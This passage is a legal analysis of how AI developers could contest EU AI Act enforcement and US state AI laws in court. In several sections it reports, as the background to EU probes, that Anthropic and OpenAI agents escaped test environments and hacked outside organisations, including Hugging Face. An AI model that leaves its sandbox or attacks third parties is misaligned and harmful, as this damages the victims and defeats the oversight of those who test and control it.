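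The nearest precedents are online platforms' challenges to two other EU laws, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The platforms failed when they attacked the substance of those laws, but Meta and TikTok won a case about fees because the Commission had used the wrong type of legal act. Developers may be able to make a similar argument about a regulation the Commission adopted for AI in July 2026.

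### What the Act requires

According to the European Commission, the Act's rules cover any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if it has no office there. Article 53 requires these providers to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy, write a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training data, and give businesses that build on the model the information they need. Providers of free, open-weight models don't have to keep the documentation or supply information to those businesses unless the model has systemic risk.

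Article 51's threshold for presuming systemic risk is a tenth of SB 53's, so a model SB 53 doesn't cover can still have extra duties in Europe. The Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its capabilities or number of users. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains.

Article 55 contains those extra duties. The duty to reduce risks covers risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its release or use, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. The word "development" matters to the dispute over tests before release.

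The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It delayed the rules for some high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and for others until August 2028, but did not change the duties in Articles 51 to 55.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93* of the Act let it demand information, evaluate a model, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

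The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for source code, model weights, the servers that run the model, and any access the provider's own employees have. They can also require the provider to switch off logs that would record the evaluators' activity.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can usually see the whole file without redactions, apart from the authorities' internal papers.

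The July amendment also allows inspections, but only for AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. Officials can enter the developer's premises in the EU, copy records and seal rooms. If national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but not whether it is necessary.

### From a decision to a court

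Developers can challenge a Commission decision in court mainly through an annulment action under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). They file it at the General Court in Luxembourg and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The deadline is two months from the day the developer receives the decision, plus ten days for distance under the court's rules. A developer that received a fine on 1 March 2027 would have until 11 May to file. The court can annul a decision if the Commission lacked the power to make it, broke an essential procedural rule, violated EU law or misused its powers.

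The company that receives a decision has standing to challenge it. Others normally have to show that the decision concerns them directly and individually, which is very difficult. In *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), a German importer of clementines challenged a decision about import duties. The Court of Justice rejected the challenge because anyone could import clementines, so the decision didn't concern the company individually. By the same reasoning, the AI Act doesn't concern OpenAI individually, because any company could train a large model. A later treaty change relaxed the test for some general rules, but the Court held in *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami* (2013) that this doesn't cover legislation. The deadline for suing over the original Act also passed in October 2024.

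Article 277 TFEU lets developers contest the Act's validity even after the deadline for challenging it directly has passed. A company that challenges a decision in time can also argue that the law behind it is invalid, which lawyers call a plea of illegality. If the judges agreed that part of Article 55 violated a fundamental right, they would refuse to apply that part and annul a fine that depended on it. The provision would formally remain in force, but the Commission would struggle to use it against anyone else.

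Suing doesn't suspend a decision. To have it suspended, the developer has to ask the court's president for interim relief and show that it has a plausible case, that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the court rules, and that its interests outweigh the public's. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, failed this test in February 2024. It said its new duties under the Digital Markets Act could expose secrets about how TikTok profiles users, but the president found no real risk of disclosure.

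In September 2023, the president of the General Court suspended Amazon's duty under the Digital Services Act to publish a database of advertisements. The vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed that order six months later. He accepted that Amazon had a plausible case and would probably suffer irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the public interest in applying the law. A frontier developer seeking a similar suspension would probably face the same problem, because the Commission would argue that any delay endangers the public.

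The courts have more power over fines than over other decisions. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that they have unlimited jurisdiction over penalties under the Act, so they can raise a fine as well as reduce it. A final ruling may take a long time. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in an antitrust case in 2009, and the Court of Justice did not confirm that the fine was invalid until 2024.

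### Which acts a developer can challenge

In *IBM v Commission* (1981), the Court of Justice held that companies can challenge only acts that change their legal position, not the steps leading to those acts. The same rule would probably apply to developers challenging acts taken under the AI Act.

| Commission act | Can the developer seek annulment? |
|---|---|
| Designating a model as having systemic risk | Yes |
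| Rejecting arguments that a model above 10²⁵ operations has no systemic risk | Probably |
| Requesting information under Article 91 | Probably, if the developer must answer |
| Demanding access to a model | Yes |
| Requiring a developer to restrict or withdraw a model | Yes |
| Opening an investigation or sending preliminary findings | No |
| Imposing a fine | Yes |
| Publishing or approving the Code of Practice | Probably not |

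It is less certain whether a provider can challenge a request for information, because Article 91 doesn't call these requests decisions. Other EU laws distinguish a simple request, which a company may ignore, from a binding one. But a provider must answer an Article 91 request and can be fined if it doesn't, so a court would probably let it challenge the request.

Companies in other industries have successfully challenged information requests for being vague. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a long antitrust questionnaire because the Commission hadn't clearly explained what it suspected. An AI developer could cite that ruling if the Commission asked for every internal message about safety without saying which incident or duty it was investigating.

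The Court of Justice would probably refuse to review the Code of Practice, which explains how providers can comply with the Act, because the Code isn't binding. In *Belgium v Commission* (2018), the Court refused to review a recommendation on online gambling for the same reason. The July amendment describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and removed the Commission's power to make them binding across the EU. Providers don't have to sign the Code, and *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

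Meta could still object if the Commission fined it only for departing from the Code, because Article 55 lets a provider prove compliance by other adequate means (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). The Commission would have to explain why Meta's own methods were inadequate, and a court could review that explanation.

### What happened when platforms sued

The Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act regulates "gatekeepers", large companies that control access to online markets. The General Court has decided several challenges to both.

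| Case | What the company challenged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *ByteDance* (July 2024) | Its designation as a gatekeeper | Lost |
| *Zalando* (September 2025) | Its designation as a very large platform | Lost |
| *Meta* and *TikTok* (September 2025) | Fees that paid for supervising them | Won, but the fees stayed in force temporarily |
| *Amazon* (November 2025) | Its designation, and the law's extra duties | Lost |

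ByteDance argued that TikTok was a challenger to the established networks and earned relatively little in Europe. The General Court found that this wasn't enough to overcome the Digital Markets Act's numerical presumption, since TikTok had quickly reached half the size of Facebook. The AI Act has a similar presumption, so a developer would need specific evidence that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is less capable than its rivals. Arguing that computing power is a crude measure would not be enough.

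Zalando, an online fashion shop, argued that only customers who saw other sellers' products should count as users of its platform. It couldn't identify those customers, so the court let the Commission count all 83 million. Gaps in records may also count against AI developers that can't separate European users or particular training runs.

Amazon brought the broadest challenge. In a plea of illegality, it argued that online shops don't create the dangers the Digital Services Act is meant to address. The General Court accepted that the extra duties were costly and interfered with Amazon's freedom to conduct a business, but found them justified. It also rejected Amazon's arguments about property, equal treatment, free expression and confidential information. Zalando, ByteDance and Amazon each appealed or said they would, but the rulings suggest that a direct challenge to the AI Act would be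 difficult.

### Proportionality and business freedom

Developers could challenge more obligations on proportionality than on any other ground. To be proportionate, a measure must be suitable for its aim, go no further than necessary, and not impose a burden out of proportion to its benefit. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights separately protects the freedom to conduct a business, but lawmakers can limit that freedom for a good reason if the limit is proportionate.

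Judges usually intervene on complicated technical and economic questions only if a measure is manifestly inappropriate. They do sometimes strike down a law. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice invalidated a directive that made telecoms companies store data about nearly everyone's communications. But it did so mainly to protect privacy, which courts guard more closely than a company's costs.

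A developer would do better to challenge a particular demand. Suppose the Commission wanted a copy of a model's weights to test whether the model could carry out cyberattacks. The developer could argue that evaluators could run the same tests over a secure connection, with less risk of the weights being stolen. The Commission's rules require access to be appropriate to the evaluation's purpose, so the Commission would have to explain why it needed the weights.

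### Trade secrets and incriminating questions

The Act doesn't let a developer withhold information from the Commission just because it is secret, but officials must keep it confidential. In *AKZO Chemie v Commission* (1986), the Court of Justice held that the Commission must give a company the chance to go to court before handing its alleged business secrets to someone else.

The 2026 procedural rules leave a developer little time to seek interim relief before a planned disclosure. The Commission gives the developer a week to object. If the developer objects, the Commission may issue a decision and release the material as soon as a week later.

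Companies also have a limited right not to incriminate themselves. *Orkem v Commission* (1989) concerned a French chemicals producer that the Commission suspected of joining a cartel. The Court of Justice held that a company must hand over documents and answer factual questions, even if the answers help prove its guilt, but needn't admit that it broke the law.

Under *Orkem*, OpenAI would have to say when its agents left a test environment and which systems they entered. It could probably refuse to answer "Why did you fail to reduce a systemic risk?", because the question assumes the violation the Commission has to prove. This protection wouldn't cover existing emails in which engineers admitted a mistake.

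### Unclear duties and new powers

The principle of legal certainty requires EU rules to be clear enough for companies to know what to do. Developers could argue that phrases such as "sufficiently detailed" are too vague, but a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, explains what a training summary should contain. Zalando made a similar complaint about how to count users, which failed.

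OpenAI could have a better argument against a fine based on when the violation occurred. Its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, after the Act's duties began but before the article on fines took effect on 2 August. The Charter forbids retroactive criminal penalties, and EU courts have applied the same principle to antitrust fines. The Commission could answer that lawmakers had published the fines two years earlier, so OpenAI knew they were coming. It could also look for a failure that continued after 2 August, such as an inadequate risk assessment that OpenAI never corrected.

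Developers could also challenge the Commission's power to issue emergency orders. The July implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, if the case is urgent and it finds an apparent violation. The Act lets the Commission have models restricted but doesn't mention interim measures for general-purpose models, so a developer could argue that the Commission gave itself a power that only lawmakers could grant.

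The *Meta* and *TikTok* rulings would help the developer, because the General Court annulled the fees after finding that the Commission had set out an essential part of the calculation in the wrong type of act. But in *Camera Care v Commission* (1980), the Court of Justice let the Commission order interim measures in antitrust cases even though the antitrust regulation then in force didn't mention them. The Commission could argue that a power to restrict a model implies a power to do so quickly. The outcome is hard to predict. The developer would have to raise the point when it received an order, because it probably couldn't have challenged the regulation directly.

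### The planned investigations

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations during tests. The companies voluntarily gave the Commission some documents, but officials found these insufficient and sent formal requests in October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that each company received two requests and that the Commission had their replies by 24 November.

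Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that people familiar with the matter expect formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The companies could not challenge the opening of an investigation, so a first lawsuit would more likely follow a demand for access, an order restricting a model or a fine.

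### Does the Act cover tests before release?

Developers' main defence may be that the Act doesn't apply to research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exclusion. On a literal reading, an unreleased model in a cybersecurity test falls outside the Act even if the test goes badly wrong.

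According to a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission won't apply the rules during testing but considers that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. This compromise is sensible, but Article 2(8) contains no exception for escapes. A model that breaks into a company's computers has affected the market without anyone having placed it on the market.

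*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out that the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing when the agents reached the internet. Developers would reply that the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and that nobody intended these agents to attack real companies.

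Article 55 gives the Commission a stronger argument, because a duty to reduce risks from "development" would mean little if it began only after release. Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the systemic-risk test, and they can learn this during training. Developers could answer that Article 55 concerns models that later reach the market, so it doesn't bring a purely experimental model within the Act. The dispute would then depend partly on whether the company was in fact developing the model for release.

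A model can also count as on the market without a public launch. The European Commission's *General FAQ* includes models that a company uses internally for work essential to a service it sells. According to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the exception for other internal uses doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. These documents don't bind the courts, but they would support the Commission's case against a developer that used an unreleased model to write code for its products. Researchers can also lose their exemption unexpectedly. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish a model or code on GitHub or Hugging Face alongside a scientific paper may fall under the Act.

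The exemption is probably a good defence for an experimental model that never left the developer's laboratory. It is a weaker defence for an escaped model that the developer was preparing to sell, and no defence for a model that was already on the EU market when the test took place. The Commission can therefore avoid much of the dispute by focusing on released models, or on how a company assesses risks across successive versions.

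### Compared with the United States

Free speech objections are much weaker in the EU. The Charter protects companies' freedom of expression, but courts readily accept proportionate limits on it. In *Philip Morris Brands* (2016), the Court of Justice upheld large health warnings on cigarette packets and a ban on some promotional claims, even true ones. The strongest argument against SB 53, that it compels opinions about catastrophic risk, would probably fail against Article 55. Providers covered by Article 55 also give most of their risk assessments to the Commission and don't have to publish them.

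Property and search objections are weaker too. EU lawmakers can usually regulate how a company uses its property without compensating it, and officials don't always need a judge's approval before inspecting business premises. Developers also can't raise the objections that arise from the division of power between US states and the federal government. The nearest equivalent would be a claim that the EU's power to regulate the internal market didn't authorize it to pass the Act. The Court of Justice annulled a tobacco advertising directive on that ground in 2000, but the AI Act seems safer because without it there could have been 27 different sets of national rules.

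Developers have a stronger claim against answering incriminating questions in the EU than in the United States, where companies have no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. They can also challenge ordinary business rules as disproportionate, whereas US courts uphold such rules if they have any rational basis. For example, a developer facing a demand for model weights can ask an EU court whether a less intrusive request would have worked, without first showing that the demand violates a right such as free speech. EU judges can also recalculate a fine themselves, although they could increase it.

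## How do the answers differ for rules on deployers and on AI output?

Most objections are weaker against rules for companies that use AI (deployers) than against duties on frontier developers, because a deployer usually acts in the state that regulates it and ordinary discrimination law already covers many of its decisions. The exception is equal protection, which barely matters for the safety laws but was the federal government's entire case against Colorado. Rules on AI output face the most serious free speech objections because they target particular content. A federal judge has struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, and an appeals court has put Minnesota's ban on fake nude images on hold.

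### xAI's suit against Colorado

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, covered "high-risk" AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home or a loan. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of characteristics such as race or sex. The law exempted systems used to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

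In its April 2026 suit, xAI argued on free speech grounds that the law would make it change Grok's answers to match Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. Baker Botts notes that xAI cited *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado couldn't make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. The trade association NetChoice supported xAI, arguing that every stage of AI development involves protected editorial judgments.

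That argument seems too broad. An employer that writes its own scoring sheet for job applicants also makes judgments, but the First Amendment doesn't give it a right to score women lower. In *Pittsburgh Press v. Human Relations Commission* (1973), the Supreme Court let a city stop a newspaper from listing jobs under "male" and "female" headings, because the discrimination itself was illegal. A chatbot's answer to a history question is more like a wedding website than a job applicant's score is, but SB 24-205 mostly didn't regulate such answers. xAI had a stronger argument against the developer's duty to publish a statement on how it managed foreseeable risks of discrimination, which resembles the climate risk reporting requirement that the Ninth Circuit blocked in *Sanchez*.

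xAI's second claim was that Colorado was regulating work done entirely elsewhere, since the company is based in California and has no Colorado office. Its third was vagueness. It complained that the law left "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination" undefined. The law did define the first two, though broadly, so only the third was a real gap. The fourth claim was equal protection.

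### The federal equal protection claim

The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment stops states from treating similar people differently without a good enough reason. Courts apply strict scrutiny when a state classifies people by race and a somewhat less demanding test when it classifies them by sex. Most other distinctions, such as those between large and small companies, need only a rational basis.

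The Justice Department asked to join xAI's case on 24 April, and the court agreed the same day. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the judge relied on the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which gives the federal government an unconditional right to join an equal protection case that the Attorney General certifies as important to the public. That right doesn't cover free speech or Commerce Clause claims, which may explain why the department raised neither.

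The Justice Department (2026) objected to two parts of Colorado's law, one of which was the duty to prevent unintentional disparities. Suppose a lender's model never sees applicants' race but approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of black applicants. The department argued that a lender facing liability would adjust the model by race until the rates matched, and that Colorado would then be responsible for racial discrimination.

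*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) gives this argument some support. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few black candidates had scored well enough. The Supreme Court held that this was illegal discrimination against the candidates who had passed, though it relied on a federal statute, not the Constitution. But in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Court allowed claims over unintentional disparities in housing, while warning that they must not lead to quotas. The lender could also respond without looking at anyone's race, for instance by dropping a factor that does little to predict repayment.

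The department's other objection, to the exemption for diversity, was more convincing. The exemption protected a company that favoured one group to increase diversity, but not a company that favoured the other. Colorado could have answered that it only exempted such programmes from this statute, and that federal law still applied to them. But in *Reitman v. Mulkey* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down a California provision that gave property owners a right to discriminate, because it involved the state in private discrimination. A court could have removed Colorado's exemption and kept the rest of the law.

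### A pause, then a different law

No judge has ruled on any of these claims. The parties asked for a pause on 24 April, and a magistrate judge granted it on 27 April without considering whether the law was valid. The order bars Colorado's attorney general from ever investigating or penalising violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction. It also covers any law that replaced SB 24-205 in the same legislative session. The order isn't limited to violations by xAI, so it probably protects more companies than an injunction for xAI alone would.

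Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. The legislature dropped provisions including the duty of reasonable care, deployers' risk programmes and yearly impact assessments, according to *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) by the law firm Jones Walker. The new law also removes every reference to algorithmic discrimination, according to CFO Dive.

On a literal reading, the duties in SB 24-205 have applied since 30 June 2026, when they were due to start, because the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeals them only from 1 January 2027. Jones Walker's statement that SB 24-205 will never take effect may therefore not be quite right. This makes little practical difference, because only the attorney general can enforce the duties and the court order covers the whole period.

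From 2027, a developer must give each deployer information about a decision-making tool, including its intended uses, known limitations and the categories of data used to train it. A deployer must tell people when it uses such a tool. If it contributes to a decision against someone, the deployer must explain the tool's role within 30 days, let the person correct wrong data, and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

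These changes leave xAI with a much weaker case. The law no longer contains the exemption for diversity or the terms xAI called vague. Developers disclose information to business customers, not the public, and the law protects trade secrets, which California's AB 2013 doesn't. xAI might also struggle to show standing. The law excludes a chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, and the company's usage policy forbids using its output for them. xAI could keep Grok outside the law by adopting such a policy, unless it wants to sell Grok for those decisions.

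Colorado adopted the rules for the new law on 19 November, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). xAI has 28 days from their final adoption to seek an injunction, so the deadline would be 17 December if that period began on the 19th. The law firm Moore & Van Allen warns in *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) that xAI may not file. In that case no ruling would end the pause, and Colorado would have to ask the court to lift it.

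### Minnesota's ban on fake nude images

Minnesota's law applies directly to AI output. It bans companies from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original picture. Each violation can cost a company up to $500,000, and victims can seek damages. Only one of the 198 legislators who voted opposed it.

xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. According to Fortune (2026), it didn't contest the state's interest in banning the distribution of fake nudes without consent, but it said the law went much further. News From The States describes one of the complaint's examples, a picture of bare-chested government officials including the President and Vice President. xAI argued that the law would cover such a picture because it treats a breast as an intimate part.

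Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, quotes his reasoning that a company that genuinely feared irreparable harm would not have waited nearly three months after the law passed to sue. He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) notes.

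The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, blocked the law on 2 October while it considers xAI's appeal. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. Press reports describe the whole law as on hold, but after *Trump v. CASA* the order may protect only xAI.

Frank's reasoning about delay could also affect the safety laws. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, so a developer that sued in late December would have waited nine months, and a judge might question whether it needed urgent help. But the Eighth Circuit's order suggests that delay may not be enough to defeat a plausible free speech claim.

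The Justice Department took no side on the injunction in its August statement in the case. It argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and that a patchwork of state rules could slow AI development (Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI’s Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban*). The main federal law is the Take It Down Act, which prohibits publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request (White & Case's *AI meets the gavel*). A state law that goes further than a federal one doesn't necessarily conflict with it, and a company can easily remove published images while also refusing to generate them.

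The free speech question is closer. The law depends on what an image shows, so a court would probably apply strict scrutiny. Two precedents help Minnesota. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and upheld the conviction of a man who had put a child's face on a sexual image of adults. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a ban on sharing private sexual images without consent. Minnesota can also point to the scale of the problem, as the attorney general's office cites an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

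But both precedents involved people who shared the images. xAI can argue that Minnesota could punish those who make or share fake nudes without penalising the company that supplies the tool. It could also cite *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. xAI says Grok has "rigorous protections", and it has sued users it accuses of evading them (The Straits Times' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in xAI lawsuit*). If the law penalises a company whenever a user gets around a reasonable filter, 1,000 evasions could cost it $500 million.

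Minnesota has also asked for the case to be dismissed because xAI lacks standing, according to the *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* page on AI Challenge Watch, a site that tracks such suits. xAI's defence of its safeguards makes this argument harder for xAI to rebut, since a company that doesn't intend to produce banned images may have little to fear from the ban. Its example of the bare-chested officials probably matters because it gives xAI something lawful that it wants to produce and that Minnesota might penalise.

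### Election deepfakes and Section 230

In 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a parody video that used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to mock her presidential campaign. California then passed AB 2839, which restricted the distribution of deceptive AI-made content about elections, and AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label it. Kohls sued in *Kohls v. Bonta*, and companies including X joined the litigation.

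Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 and ruled against both laws in August 2025. He applied strict scrutiny to AB 2839 and thought California had less restrictive options, such as answering false videos with true information. The law allowed labeled parody, but a label of the required size would have filled the screen in Kohls's video.

A ban on fake nudes is easier to defend than AB 2839. Courts protect political speech most strongly, and a campaign can answer a fake video with a real one. When classmates share a fake nude of a woman, telling them it is fake does little to help her.

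Mendez ruled against AB 2655 on a different ground, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. This federal law bars treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, and it overrides inconsistent state laws. California therefore couldn't make X liable for leaving up a video that Kohls had made.

Section 230 will probably help AI developers much less. It protects a company only from liability for other people's content, and anyone responsible even "in part" for creating content counts as its provider. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a flat-sharing site had helped create discriminatory profiles by requiring users to state their sex and sexual orientation. An image model contributes far more, because the user supplies a photo and a sentence and the model produces every pixel of the result. During a Supreme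 Court argument in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 might not cover AI-generated text. No appeals court appears to have settled the question.

A single company can fall on both sides of this distinction. If someone makes a fake nude with another tool and posts it on X, Section 230 would generally protect X from state liability for hosting it. If Grok made the image, Section 230 would probably not protect the company from liability for creating it. This may be why xAI's Minnesota suit appears to rely only on the First Amendment.

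### Chatbot and hiring-tool laws

No company appears to have sued over a chatbot law. Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shows which duties would be easiest to challenge. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, operators must tell users they are talking to an AI, estimate their ages, prepare for conversations about suicide, and protect teenagers from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence.

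The duty to tell people that a chatbot is an AI should pass the *Zauderer* test, because the disclosure is a plain fact about a product. The rule on emotional dependence is more vulnerable, because it concerns what the chatbot says and how warmly it says it. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children, and an operator could argue that chatbot conversations deserve the same protection as video games.

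Recent suits over social media suggest how companies would contest a stronger chatbot warning. On 13 November 2026, NetChoice challenged a New York law that makes platforms warn users about possible mental health harms. NetChoice objects that users can't skip the warnings, which appear at sign-in and again after hours of use, according to The Straits Times' *New York sued over law requiring social media ‘warning label’*. A federal judge blocked a similar Colorado law in November 2025, and the state has appealed. A chatbot warning would face the same objection if it stated a disputed scientific conclusion or repeatedly interrupted the conversation.

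Hiring-tool laws have attracted even less litigation. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers to have an independent auditor test certain hiring tools for bias and to publish a summary. Nobody appears to have challenged it in court. In the main hiring-tool case, *Mobley v. Workday*, an applicant who had been turned down for more than 100 jobs sued the software company Workday under existing discrimination law. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin let him argue that Workday was acting as the employers' agent. Companies that sell hiring tools could therefore face liability even if courts struck down every law written for AI.

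### One hiring tool, seven objections

Suppose a hotel chain in New York City screens applicants with a tool built on a frontier model. From January 2027, the RAISE Act will require the model's developer to publish a safety framework. The city already requires the chain to test the tool for bias. The table compares objections to these two duties with those to a ban on generating fake nudes.

| Ground | Developer publishes a safety framework | Employer tests a hiring tool for bias | Company prevents its tool from making fake nudes |
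|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Serious for predictions about catastrophe | Weak | Serious |
| Trade secrets | Weak, because the developer can redact | Weak for the employer | Hardly arises |
| Searches | Weak unless outsiders need access | Weak | Moderate if officials want users' images |
| Vagueness | Weak against the law as a whole | Weak to moderate | Moderate |
| Interstate reach | Weak | Very weak for local jobs | Weak if the company can block by location |
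| Preemption | Very weak without a new federal law | Weak unless the state requires what federal law forbids | Strong for a host, weak for the company that generates the image |
| Equal protection | Very weak | Weak for testing, serious for preferences | Very weak |

**Speech.** Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to the hotel, and the tool recommends interviews for 150 of the men and 105 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, a ratio of 0.7. When the hotel publishes that ratio, it reports a fact about its own hiring, much as a company reports its own emissions. The hotel may dislike what readers infer, but it can add an explanation, and the city doesn't make it say that it discriminated. The developer has a better objection if New York makes it publish a prediction about how its model might contribute to a catastrophe. The fake-nudes rule raises a different problem because it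 stops a company from producing images, while the other two rules require a company to publish something.

**Trade secrets and searches.** An auditor can calculate the ratio from the tool's recommendations alone, and it reveals nothing about the model's weights or training data. Trade secrets become an issue only if someone asks to look inside the model to find out why women scored lower. Those secrets would belong to the developer, which might refuse even if the hotel agreed. Inspections would also be less intrusive, since larger employers have long had to give the federal government yearly figures on their workers' race and sex. To enforce the fake-nudes ban, a state might want users' prompts and pictures. A demand for all of them would resemble New York City's demand for Airbnb's customer data, which a judge blocked in 2019.

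**Vagueness.** The city's law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, so a hotel whose managers read every application might reasonably wonder whether it applies. Colorado's new law raises a similar question with the phrase "materially influence" a decision, which the state issued interim draft rules partly to explain (Mondaq, *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules*, 2026). These uncertainties are ordinary in business law. Minnesota's test is whether a reasonable person would believe that the body part belongs to the person shown (Engadget, *Judge refuses xAI's request to stop a Minnesota law banning 'nudify' apps*, 2026). That test is fairly clear, but courts demand more precision from a law that restricts speech.

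**Interstate reach.** The hotel is filling jobs in New York City, so the city is regulating local conduct, and the hotel can use a different tool elsewhere. The developer's framework applies to the model everywhere, but after *Ross* that alone doesn't defeat New York's law. Output rules fall somewhere in between. *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI had already changed Grok in Minnesota before Frank's September ruling, which suggests it could adapt the product for one state.

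**Preemption.** Existing federal law matters more here than for the safety laws. Federal employment law leaves room for stricter state and local rules, unless they require or allow something federal law forbids. Since 1991, it has barred employers from adjusting test scores by race or sex. A city can therefore make the hotel measure the gap, but it couldn't make the hotel add points to women's scores.

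**Equal protection.** Measuring the difference in selection rates between men and women doesn't treat any applicant differently. The hotel could then ask for a version of the tool that doesn't penalise gaps in employment. This might help women more, but it would apply to everyone. A law that demanded equal selection rates would be far more vulnerable to challenge, because the simplest way to comply would be to favour applicants of one sex. The RAISE Act doesn't classify people by race or sex. A developer could object only that the $500 million threshold treats large companies worse than small ones, and a court would almost certainly accept that a legislature may start with the largest.

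### When one company has both roles

These distinctions depend on the duty, so one company can have strong objections to one rule and weak ones to another. If OpenAI used its own model to screen job applicants, it would have an employer's arguments against a bias test and a developer's arguments against a safety framework. Under Colorado's new law, a company that builds a tool and uses it only internally has a deployer's duties but doesn't count as the tool's developer.

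Colorado's law also sets out when the maker of a general model is responsible for someone else's hiring tool. The maker counts as a developer if it designed or marketed the model as a component of such a tool, but not if someone built the model into the tool without the maker's knowledge. A hotel that substantially changed the purpose of a general-purpose tool could become a developer itself. If an applicant sued under Colorado's discrimination laws, the court would divide fault between the companies, and the developer would be liable only for uses it had intended, advertised or agreed to. The law also voids most contract terms that shift such liability to the other company.

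The line is hardest to draw when a rule on use or output makes a developer retrain its model. If the New York hotel's tool keeps favouring men and no filter fixes it, the developer may have to change the underlying model, which its other customers also use, so the city's rule would affect the product nationwide. The same could happen under Minnesota's law. A company that runs an image model on its own servers can block requests from one state, but a company that publishes the model's weights can't. If Minnesota applied its ban to open-weight models, their developers might have to remove the ability to create such images before release, which would also prevent users in every state from making some lawful medical or artistic images. Developers would then have better evidence for both free speech and Commerce Clause claims. A state could reduce that risk by accepting reasonable filters and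 usage restrictions as compliance.
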